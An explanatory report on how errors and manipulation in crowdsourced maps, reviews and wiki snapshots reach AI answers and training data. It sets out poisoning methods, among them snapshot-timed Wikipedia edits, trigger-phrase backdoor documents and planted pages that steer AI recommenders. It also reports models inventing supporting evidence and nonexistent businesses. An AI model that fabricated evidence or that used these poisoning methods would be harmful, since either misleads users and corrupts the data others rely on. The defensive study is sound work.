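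Local mappers can misjudge their own streets. In *Mapping Local POIs Part 1*, a mapper describes surveying a neighborhood that had seemed reasonably well covered, though much of the data was probably outdated. Over about two months, the number of shops and other places on the map rose from 258 to 376. *Mapping Local POIs Part 3* explains that many of the additions were small shops on side streets that mappers had taken to be residential. The mapper also did most of the surveying at night, when those shops had their shutters down. The 46% rise is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many of the original 258 had closed.

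Coverage is better elsewhere. *Agreement between a web collaborative dataset and an administrative dataset*, a study of food outlets in Mexico, reports that a street audit of food outlets in Spain agreed closely with both Google Maps and OpenStreetMap. But mappers tend to visit and notice restaurants, so good coverage of them is only weak evidence that hairdressers or repair shops are covered well.

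The date of an entry's last edit doesn't reliably show whether its details are current. If a mapper fixes the spelling of a café's name today, the entry gets today's date even if nobody has checked the opening hours for six years. OpenStreetMap has a separate tag, check_date, for the day someone last confirmed the details. In the forum discussion *How can we improve POI Mapping Accuracy?*, mappers recommend Every Door, a phone app that adds this tag when a user confirms that a place still exists. British mappers can also compare restaurants with the government's register of food hygiene inspections, but both methods depend on someone choosing to check.

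Sometimes volunteers know that an area is out of date but can't fix it. In October 2025, the mapper jessiepech announced in *Updated Imagery in Gaza* (2025) that volunteers could use open satellite images from early that year to mark what the war had destroyed, for the first time since October 2023. Jessiepech asks them not to delete ruined buildings but to change the tag building=yes to demolished:building=yes. This keeps a record of the building, while programs that search for the key "building" no longer count it as standing. Any snapshot of the map from the previous two years would still show many of those buildings as standing.

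### Invented parks and other vandalism

Vandals add fake features to OpenStreetMap and delete or rename real ones. TechSpot reports that in 2010 a vandal created a fake town called West Harrisburg, with streets running over farms and forests. Some vandals add "carto-spam" for profit, which *Defacing the map* (2014) calls one of the most threatening forms of vandalism. The paper also notes that vandalism is hard to distinguish from clumsy but honest mapping, even with software built to find it. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022), which presents an automatic detector, names two obstacles to detection: the variety of forms vandalism takes and the shortage of labeled examples. These obstacles also make the overall rate of vandalism hard to estimate.

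The best-measured case began in 2017, when Niantic, the company behind Pokémon GO, started using OpenStreetMap as the game's background map. Footpaths on the map affected where the game's creatures appeared, and land use affected which kinds appeared, so some players drew nonexistent parks, paths and lakes near their homes. According to OpenStreetMap's own history of the episode, players also deleted schools, but many others added real buildings and roads.

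In *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap*, Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues (2019) found false edits by looking for their repairs. They searched the comments on changesets, the batches in which mappers upload edits, for "Pokémon" together with words such as "revert" or "delete", then traced each repair to the changeset it undid. They identified 676 vandals and 148 fixers. The median vandal's account was 35 minutes old, while the median fixer had been mapping for 4.8 years.

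Contributors undid two thirds of the vandalism within a day. The median time to a fix was 8.5 hours, but the mean was about 19 days and the longest case lasted about two years. The mean matters more to anyone who copies the map, because the few slow cases account for most of the false features in a snapshot, as they do with Wikipedia's errors. The true mean is probably longer, because the search could find only vandalism that somebody had already fixed and attributed to the game.

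Volunteers commented on 45% of the bad changesets, contacting 166 vandals, 46 of whom replied. Juhász and colleagues believe such conversations help turn some vandals into useful mappers.

### The 2023 attacks and the limit on new accounts

In October 2023, attackers tried to wipe out part of OpenStreetMap. Grinberger and Minghini (2024) reconstructed the events from chat groups, forums and software discussions in *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (VGI is volunteered geographic information). On October 20, two weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel and during Israeli airstrikes on Gaza, Israeli mappers noticed an abusive user deleting and distorting data. A day later they realized that three newly registered accounts were doing this on a large scale, with comments such as "There is no country Israel & Free Palestine".

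OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group, the volunteers who handle vandalism and disputes, banned the accounts, but new ones replaced them and together made tens of thousands of similar edits. Most of the data for Tel Aviv temporarily disappeared from the map. The attackers' scripts randomly picked objects that crossed Israel's area, including coastlines that extend far beyond it, so the damage reached Crete, Cyprus and Turkey. One user retaliated by "annexing" part of the Gaza Strip on the map.

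Few people were available for the repairs. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023*, the Data Working Group had 11 active members that quarter, five of whom handled 91% of its cases. Better scripts written during the attack sped up later repairs. The Israeli mapper zstadler (2023), in *Add the ability to rate limit edits (PR #4319)*, reported spending more than three weeks reverting vandalism and sorting out well-meant attempts to redraw what had vanished.

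Developers had been discussing a cap on editing speed for some time, and the attack led to its adoption. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* puts the starting limit at 1,000 edits an hour on a user's first day. Each corner of a building counts as an edit, so a newcomer drawing plain four-cornered houses can add about 200 an hour. This limit gives beginners plenty of room while severely restricting a script that deletes a city from the map. A later paper on the same events, *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (2025), listed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an underlying conflict between reducing vulnerability and keeping the project open.

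Honest users have run into the cap. A forum thread titled *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving buildings* concerns newcomers at humanitarian mapping events, which produce much of the building data in poor regions. In August 2025 a person with a new account tried to upload about 1,100 objects and ended up with scrambled buildings. Woazboat (2025), who reported the case in the developers' discussion, presumed that the server's cap, a defense against vandalism, had blocked some of the edits that moved building corners partway through the upload.

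A cap on volume also does nothing against a vandal who needs only one edit.

### "Jewtropolis"

On August 10, 2018, an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York and several of its landmarks after neo-Nazi and alt-right memes, changing the city's name to "Jewtropolis". Volunteers undid the change within two hours and blocked the user, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). On August 30, the name appeared over New York in Snapchat, Citi Bike, the Weather Channel's app and other services. Time noted that OpenStreetMap's own site did not show it.

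All of these apps got their maps from Mapbox, which combined OpenStreetMap with more than 130 other datasets. In *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, an analysis published the same day, Mapbox's chief executive, Eric Gundersen, wrote that the company reviewed about 70,000 map changes on an average day and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism from OpenStreetMap. Software checked each change first, using models trained on profanity and contentious terms, and a human reviewer then had to approve it.

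The software flagged the new name because it changed a major label. It did not treat "Jew" as an additional risk, since the word is common in legitimate labels. The change went into quarantine, where a reviewer approved it by mistake. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* dates the flagging to August 16, six days after volunteers had removed the name from OpenStreetMap. The approved edit took two more weeks to reach the public map. The same person had attempted more than 80 changes, and only this one got through (Villarreal, 2018, *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, Associated Press).

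News reports said the name was visible for about an hour. According to Gundersen's analysis, it was visible for four hours, starting at 4:30 a.m. New York time. The shorter figure matches the 57 minutes Mapbox took to fix the map after a customer complained. Phones that had stored the map during those four hours could keep showing the slur afterward.

Gundersen blamed the reviewer's error. "What just hurts so bad about today is the AI caught all of this," he told Bloomberg. Mapbox suspended its review system and planned to have more than one person check such changes. Nelson A. de Oliveira of the Data Working Group instead pointed to companies that use old copies of the data. His explanation deserves more weight than Gundersen gave it. If Mapbox had compared the quarantined name with the live map at any time after August 10, it would have found "New York" there, and the reviewer's mistake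 would have done no harm.

Mapbox's 50 incidents among 70,000 changes come to about 0.07%, but this is not a vandalism rate for OpenStreetMap, because one incident can involve many changes, the total includes other data sources, and Mapbox counted only the incidents it noticed. The figures still show how hard it is to rely on review alone. At 50 incidents a day, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would let one through about every 20 days.

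## Reviews, ratings and business listings in AI answers

A café's star rating is an average of opinions, so its value depends on who wrote the reviews and whether they had ever been customers. Nobody can check it the way a mapper can check opening hours, by reading the sign on the door.

Anyone with an account can review a café on Google Maps or suggest new hours for it without proving that they ate there. An owner who claims the café's listing, which Google calls a Business Profile, can normally mark the business as permanently closed. That option went missing in September 2026, according to *Google Business Profiles Permanently Closed Option Missing* (Schwartz, 2026).

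### How fake reviews change the average

Suppose the café's owner buys ten five-star reviews and all of them get past the platform's filter. The new average is

(40 × 3.8 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 202 / 50 = 4.04

If a business has n reviews averaging r stars, k new s-star reviews change the average by k(s − r) / (n + k). The ten fake reviews raise this café's rating by 0.24, but they would raise the rating of a café with 400 reviews by only 0.03.

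A platform can soften the effect with a weighted average, which gives every business some notional reviews at a typical score. With 20 notional reviews at 3.7 stars, the café's rating before the fake reviews is (20 × 3.7 + 40 × 3.8) / 60, or 3.77.

| | Before | After ten fake reviews | Shift | Rating shown to one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.80 | 4.04 | 0.24 | 3.8, then 4.0 |
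| Weighted average | 3.77 | 3.94 | 0.18 | 3.8, then 3.9 |

The weighting removes about a quarter of the shift. It also slows changes from honest reviews, because ten real customers who loved a new menu would move the rating by the same reduced amount.

Ten fake one-star reviews would lower the café's plain average by 0.56, to 3.24. Ten fake five-star reviews would raise it by less, because five stars is only 1.2 above the old average of 3.8, while one star is 2.8 below it.

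Even honest ratings can mislead, because the customers who write reviews are not a random sample. Suppose a café has 200 customers, of whom 20 would give it five stars, 160 would give it four and 20 would give it one, for an average of 3.8. If one in five of the five-star and one-star customers write a review, but only one in twenty of the four-star customers do, the café gets four fives, eight fours and four ones, for an average of 3.5. More reviews won't fix this if the same kinds of customers keep writing them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that customer ratings often track objective measures of product quality poorly.

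### How common fake reviews are

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016), a well-known study from before AI-written reviews, found that Yelp had filtered out about 16% of reviews of Boston restaurants as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to commit review fraud when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) identified products through Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to write reviews. The products' average ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that real buyers were disappointed. Because the study started with products whose sellers were known to buy reviews, it doesn't show what share of all reviews are fake.

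Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, reports that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake each year and that its software catches about 82% of those, according to Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*. In one place they describe the 6% as a share of unverified reviews only, which would make the share of all reviews lower. Trustpilot calls a review "verified" when it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience.

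The Trustpilot figure counts only the fake reviews the company caught, so it has the same weakness as the count of Wikidata rollbacks. It doesn't show that fraud has fallen since the Yelp study, because the platforms use different filters and attract different businesses.

Lerman and colleagues also looked for fake reviews that Trustpilot's filter had missed. They reasoned that people who use AI to write fakes would write more when a better or cheaper model came out, and that most of those fakes would be unverified. Using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared verified and unverified reviews of the same companies around the dates of OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings, a change driven by new models rather than lower prices.

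The researchers think the most likely explanation is that firms use AI to attack competitors, and the effect of one-star reviews on average ratings gives firms a reason to do so. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise. Another possibility is that better chatbots help honest customers write complaints, and that many of those customers don't verify their purchases. The study measures a change in the mix of ratings, so it can't determine what share of reviews AI wrote.

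Neither people nor language models reliably spot fake reviews, and they tend to miss different ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people found fake reviews with high ratings easier to identify, perhaps because they looked too good to be true. Models did worse on fake reviews with a strongly positive tone, and some, such as Grok-3, tended to call reviews real by default. A model like that would probably accept the café owner's ten five-star reviews.

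### What an AI summary leaves out

Amazon began testing AI-written summaries of customer reviews in 2023. According to *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), each summary is a paragraph that opens with "Customers say" and ends with a statement that it comes from the text of customer reviews. Amazon says it uses only themes that several verified purchases have in common. This rule keeps out a single invented complaint, but it doesn't stop a seller who organizes a batch of similar reviews. In the market that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied, sellers typically had reviewers buy the product and then refunded them, so the purchases were real.

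The summary also drops most of the quality signals attached to the reviews. One of the camera summaries that Wang and colleagues used described customers as "thrilled with the results" but left out how many reviewers had mentioned reliability and when they wrote. Yet the camera's one-star reviews included one from a photographer whose shutter had jammed after the warranty ended.

Review dates matter even more for a café, which can change its cook or its owner. If 30 people praised the food three years ago and six have complained about it since the cook left, "customers praise the food" would be a fair summary of all the reviews, but it wouldn't reliably tell a reader what the food is like now.

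AI summaries can also change the tone of reviews. When *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested older models on Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo, and in 21% of those by the much smaller Phi-3-mini. Newer models may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues measured how much AI summaries sway buyers by asking 278 people in the United States to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags as purchases for a friend. Participants read each product's description, then either an AI summary or four real reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries by hand to give each product a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

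On average, a summary moved people's attitudes by 0.64 points on a five-point scale in the direction of its verdict. In the study's fitted model, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.6 points when it came after them. A positive summary raised them by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively, perhaps partly because attitudes toward a product that already looks good have little room to rise.

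When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants' opinions moved more toward the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. But the experiment required everyone to look at both, and a shopper who reads only the summary has no reviews to check it against.

### How AI recommenders use ratings and reviews

A recommendation goes further than a summary because the AI system decides which businesses the user hears about. PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's Bakery to deny fake July 31* (2026) reports Google executives' explanation that AI Mode, the company's conversational search, turns a request into several related queries, searches reviews and lists suggestions.

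Small differences in rating can greatly change what an AI shopper picks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed a model eight products at a time, such as staplers or toothpaste. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, review count and badges. For a product with a 10% chance of being picked, an extra 0.1 stars raised the chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1.

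These figures come from a fitted equation in which each extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds of selection by a fixed amount. For GPT-4.1 the multiplier is 2.29, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2.29 to 9, or 20.3%. The same equation gives a rough idea of what the café owner's ten fake reviews might buy, counting both the higher displayed rating and the rise from 40 reviews to 50:

| Chance that the model picks the café | Before | After, plain average | After, weighted average |
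|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 41% | 23% |

This calculation assumes that the models would treat cafés like the household goods in the experiment, which nobody has tested. But it shows that a 0.2-star shift may not be minor when a model makes the choice, and that how a platform averages ratings can matter greatly.

The equation treats the rating and the number of reviews as separate influences, so it can't show whether a model gives less weight to 4.8 stars from five people than to 4.8 stars from 5,000. A "Sponsored" tag made the models slightly less likely to pick a product, while the store's "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance of being picked to between 20% and 43%.

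Cherep and colleagues had 17 AI models choose between pairs of similar products in a simulated store, in more than 80,000 trials. Fourteen of the models favored the higher-rated product by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. Thirty people who chose between the same pairs favored it by 5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For most models, a larger gap in ratings did not make the preference much stronger. If that pattern holds elsewhere, fake reviews help a business most when they lift its rating just above its nearest rival's.

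The models also responded to claims they could not check. When two products had the same rating and price, adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" shifted most models' choices by about 10 to 60 points. Telling a model that the user cared little about other customers' opinions largely removed the effect of ratings, but few people would think to say this when asking for a café recommendation.

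Review text can influence a product's ranking even if its star rating stays the same. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, collected products and reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao and had two language models rank the products. They added a sentence of generic praise to some reviews of the product that a model had ranked last. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose, although the praise contained no new facts. Such padding is hard to notice because only 20% of the review text they sampled concerned concrete features.

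The defense extracts specific claims, such as "the battery lasts all day", discards vague praise and merges claims that mean the same thing. Ten fake reviews that all call a café's coffee "amazing" would then have little effect. But the method doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a single false statement that the café is quiet would remain. Merging also loses information when the repetition is honest, because 30 separate reports of food poisoning are stronger evidence than one.

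AI systems also read reviews outside the big platforms, on forums and blogs that anyone can post to. In March 2026, Chinese state television exposed companies that planted fake reviews online and got an invented brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested 12 models against this tactic without putting anything false on the web. They saved the search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one, and asked the models for recommendations.

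The models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. Among the 15 categories, the average rate was highest for dining (81.7%) and lowest for phones and computers (22.8%). Luo and Chen attribute the difference to what the models had already learned. A model has learned the names of the major phone makers, but it can't have learned the name of every restaurant, so it doesn't treat an unfamiliar one as suspicious.

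When only one page was altered, it fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time if it was the top result, but had little effect lower down. For more than half of the queries, the top result was a page of user-written content.

Telling models to be skeptical did not help, and it raised the failure rate of the closed-source models by 24 points on average. Two models also became easier to fool when they were allowed to reason at length before answering. Models that recommended the fake often supported it with invented evidence, such as "community discussion" that was not in the altered pages. The test assumes that an attacker has already reached the top three results, which may be difficult for a popular search. It also removed the real brand from the altered pages, and models resisted better on average when a fake recommendation appeared alongside the real ones.

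### Open businesses that Google's AI reported as closed

Ratings affect which café a person chooses, but a false report that a café has closed can rule it out entirely. In July 2026, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, included the claim that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close on July 31. The bakery had no plans to close. CBC News' *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026) traced the error to an Illinois bakery with the same name.

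In CTV News' *Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant not closing despite AI rumours*, owner Amanda Herrfort said customers had been asking about a closure for days before someone sent her a screenshot on July 18. She typed a correction into Google's AI chatbot, which replied that it would fix the problem. The answer later appeared to be correct, but that doesn't show that her message caused the change. PPC Land notes that the CBC's account mentions no formal way to report such errors.

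Google told CTV News that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that problems can arise from "an absence of high quality information on the web". That explanation fits this case poorly, because Herrfort said that the Ontario bakery's own website came up normally and mentioned no closure. The web may have lacked a page stating that the bakery was not closing, but businesses rarely publish such a page unless a rumor is already circulating.

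The Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, had a similar problem that month. A customer told co-owner Chanel Bush that an AI Overview had listed the shop as permanently closed and given its address as 4041 Erie Street instead of 4081. In News 5 Cleveland's *We're open local bookstore battles false Google AI summary*, the reporter ran the search and got an answer saying the shop was open. Google did not respond before the station's deadline.

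Bush already controlled the shop's Business Profile. Even so, *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* (Weitzenkamp, 2026) reports that the answer switched between correct and incorrect for weeks, and at one point said the shop had never existed. When Bush asked the chatbot where the information came from, it named a different source each time. Those replies are weak evidence of the real cause, because a model can also invent its explanations.

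Bush's supporters left reviews to show that the shop was open. Their motive was honest, but people who write reviews to save a shop are another self-selected group, and their ratings may be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would think. Bush also linked a drop in sales to the false answer. At least one customer stayed away because of it, but nobody measured how much of the drop it caused.

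In Japan, a Google AI summary on July 10 contained the false claim that the textile wholesaler Iwate Sen'i had stopped trading and entered court-ordered liquidation. *Google's AI falsely declares Japanese company bankrupt* gives a likely explanation, based on research by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun and the executive Yoshitaka Watabe. A regional newspaper had reported the liquidation of another clothing wholesaler in the same town, but the headline didn't name the company and the text was behind a paywall. Google flagged the claim as unsubstantiated on July 19. It told Asahi Shimbun only that AI systems can misread information or miss its context.

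### Telling copied errors from invented ones

None of these reports traced the false closure to a bad entry in crowdsourced data. In Ontario, and probably in Japan, the system attached a true report to the wrong business. The cause in Ohio is unknown. Correcting a listing can fix an error that an AI system copied from it, but may not fix a mix-up between two businesses with similar names.

To find the cause, an investigator needs to know what the listing showed at the time and which pages the system retrieved. If the café's listing showed eight o'clock and the AI answer repeated it, the error probably came from the listing. If the listing correctly showed six, the system may have used an old copy of the listing, another website or another café's hours, or the model may have generated a time without any source. Users usually see only the answer, so they can't tell which of these happened.

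Some reports describe outdated business details that remain in AI answers after a correction. Map Observer's *Fixing Google AI Overviews Business Hours Errors* (2026) says that AI Overviews often show old opening hours even when the owner has a verified Business Profile. Map Observer writes for marketing agencies and business owners, and its "often" is not based on a measured rate. PPC Land also mentions reports of AI Overviews showing wrong phone numbers when the Business Profile had the right ones.

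Other errors have no apparent source. A Denver bankruptcy law firm says that Google's AI summary referred to a review of the firm that doesn't exist (Dupont, 2026, *Google Erroneously Removed Biz Profile, Colo. Law Firm Says*). Whether an error has a source can matter legally. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over false statements about two publishers, partly because AI Overviews contained claims found in no source.

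The company VOYGR tried to measure such failures in its *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, but it has an interest in the result because it sells a service that checks whether businesses exist and are open. In February and March 2026, it gave 345 requests about places in more than 50 cities to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. It tested the models in seven configurations, with web search on or off, for a total of 2,415 evaluations.

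VOYGR's examples include both invented places and closed ones. When asked for the top five yoga studios in a district of Portland, Claude without web search named four that didn't exist and gave prices and instructor details for them. When VOYGR asked for help booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had permanently closed, all seven configurations gave booking advice. The models may have been repeating information that was once true. Searching the web didn't prevent the error, perhaps because old pages about a restaurant stay online after it closes.

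The overall failure rates are harder to interpret. VOYGR says that even the best system recommended a nonexistent, closed or misplaced business 8% of the time. That figure seems to be 100% minus the system's accuracy score of 92%, a score that counts each serious failure twice. Gemini had the same 92% score, but VOYGR reports its serious failure rate as 1.6%.

VOYGR also used Gemini as the judge and checked each place against Google Search and Google Maps. If Google Maps wrongly listed an open café as closed, a model that recommended it would lose points for a correct answer.

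## How wiki snapshots carry errors into training data

A language model can repeat an error that volunteers corrected years ago, because developers train models on stored copies of wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes snapshots of its wikis, and developers download them, strip out the formatting, and mix the text with web pages, code and academic papers before training. No one routinely checks details such as birth dates during this process.

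### From the live wiki to the training mix

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes these steps in unusual detail. The developers used March 2023 copies of the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. They stripped the markup with a program called WikiExtractor and dropped documents of 25 words or fewer to remove template pages and pages the software had failed to read.

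Footnotes and "citation needed" notes are also markup, so this kind of cleaning tends to remove an article's quality signals along with its bold type. It may also remove infoboxes, which are markup too, but the article's sentences often repeat the same facts. Other versions of Wikipedia keep infobox-style data but omit the references, such as a dataset released by Wikimedia Enterprise (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service.

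Keeping the signs of doubt might not help much. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents containing made-up facts, with clear notices that the documents were false. The notices weakened the effect of outlandish claims but not of plausible ones, so they may not work for an error like a birth date that is one year off.

Web pages go through more filters than Wikipedia does. Olmo 3's developers removed spam, very short pages, repetitive text and pages that were not in English, then cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by deleting duplicates. When several pages were nearly identical, they kept the most recent one, which helps remove stale entries. But they prepared the Wikipedia copy separately, so their training data could contain a 2023 article with an old value and a 2024 web page with the new one.

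These filters don't check facts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated planting short texts in the comment sections of web pages and ran the pages through Olmo 3's filters. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of those with their original comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed planted nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

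### How much of the mix is Wikipedia

Early language models relied heavily on Wikipedia. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a dataset from 2020, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). In Olmo 3's main training mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.04%.

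The percentage has fallen mainly because the rest of the data has grown. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a small research mix of 60 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia made up 6.0%, about 140 times its share in Olmo 3. Yet that 6.0% is 3.62 billion tokens, not much more than Olmo 3 used. Olmo 3's 0.04% share can still include most of Wikipedia's errors.

Developers can also repeat a source, which gives the model several chances to learn each of its errors. Olmo 3's developers repeated some sources but not Wikipedia:

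| Source in Olmo 3's main mix | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Science PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |
| Other web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |

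Neither Wikidata nor OpenStreetMap is on this list, so their entries presumably reach such a model through articles and web pages that repeat them. Wikipedia's text can reach a model the same way. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix with no separate Wikipedia source and no repeated documents, but most of its text comes from the web, where many sites copy Wikipedia.

Most developers don't publish enough to make such a table. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) complain that most open model releases give little more than a total token count. They promise a full count by source for their own model. *Motif 3* (2026) is more typical. It gives a total of 12.5 trillion tokens and attributes about 70% of them to a public collection from Nvidia, but says its list of sources is incomplete.

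Without a full list of the training data, outsiders can't work out how much Wikipedia text a model was trained on, how many times that text was repeated or how old the copy was. The "knowledge cutoff" that developers announce doesn't reveal the copy's age, because it usually refers to the newest data in the mix. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its Wikipedia copy is 21 months older.

### Which errors a snapshot catches

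Suppose someone makes a bad edit at a random moment and it stays live for a time L. If Wikimedia takes a snapshot once every R, and L is shorter than R, the chance that a snapshot catches the edit is

L / R

If a snapshot is taken every 30 days (43,200 minutes), an edit that lasts 41 minutes has a 41 / 43,200, or about 0.1%, chance of appearing in one. An error that lasts longer than the interval between snapshots is certain to appear in at least one. The false claim about John Seigenthaler, which stayed up for about four months, would have appeared in about four monthly snapshots.

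A developer usually trains on one snapshot, which contains whatever errors are on the site when Wikimedia takes it. The number of bad entries in that copy therefore matters more than what happens to any single edit. In the earlier hypothetical case, whose rates are illustrative, not measured, the snapshot would contain about 7 crude errors and 3,650 subtle ones, because subtle errors last so much longer. Subtle errors would be only 1% of the bad edits but 99.8% of the bad entries in the snapshot. Vandals would have to make 525,600 crude edits a day to add as many errors to the snapshot.

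Revert times also suggest that snapshots capture more long-lived errors than short-lived ones. Carlini and colleagues examined edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by editors' comments. About half of the reverted edits lasted less than five minutes, but about a tenth lasted more than a day. Of 1,000 such edits, the 500 reverted fastest would be live for at most 42 hours in total, and the 100 reverted slowest for at least 2,400 hours. On average, a snapshot would therefore contain at least 57 times as many of the slowest 100 as of the fastest 500. This understates the share of lasting errors, because the data exclude errors that nobody reverted.

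Most errors in training data are inconspicuous mistakes rather than the vandalism that makes the news. A false report of a celebrity's death attracts attention, so editors usually remove it long before the next snapshot, but a wrong year in the article on a minor architect can stay up through dozens.

Taking snapshots less often reduces the number of snapshots in which a short-lived edit could appear, but it doesn't make each one cleaner, because the number of errors on the site at any moment doesn't depend on the snapshot schedule.

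### Predictable snapshot times

The L / R formula assumes that the timing of an edit is independent of the timing of the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. Wikimedia's snapshots followed a regular, public schedule, so a vandal could in principle time an edit to appear in a snapshot even if editors reverted it soon afterward.

The researchers estimated that an attacker could have placed false content in 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way if no other defense had interfered. They based this on past edits and did not alter any articles. In practice, limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep an attacker well below that figure. But the estimate also assumes only one attempt per article. When the study came out, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

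The estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were more exposed than the English one. This matters because multilingual training sets tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on the 104 largest language editions.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could predict when a particular article would be copied. Or it could delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The researchers estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

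A delay would do much less to remove lasting errors. In the hypothetical case above, it would remove all 7 crude edits but leave about 3,640 of the 3,650 subtle errors, because only about ten of those reach the end of their year on any given day.

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before publication, and Wikimedia's own researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots ("dumps"), but for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish files from a new export system and to cut snapshots from two a month to one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The stated advantage of the new files is stability. An earlier Phabricator task, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives guaranteed service levels as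 the goal.

Neither task mentions poisoning, a random order or a holding period. The old system also still produces the file of current articles that many tools rely on. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but nobody has published a new estimate of how exposed the pages are.

### How many false documents it takes

One bad article is a tiny share of a training set with billions of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small number of documents could affect a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

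The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of bad documents therefore mattered far more than their share, which is another reason not to be reassured by Wikipedia's 0.04%.

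But the experiment is weak evidence about false facts. The trigger appeared nowhere in the clean data, so adding more clean data didn't contradict it. Every document that names Paris as the capital of France contradicts a false claim about the capital, and a larger dataset contains more of those documents. The result may apply better to obscure facts, because extra data may never mention them, but the experiment didn't test this.

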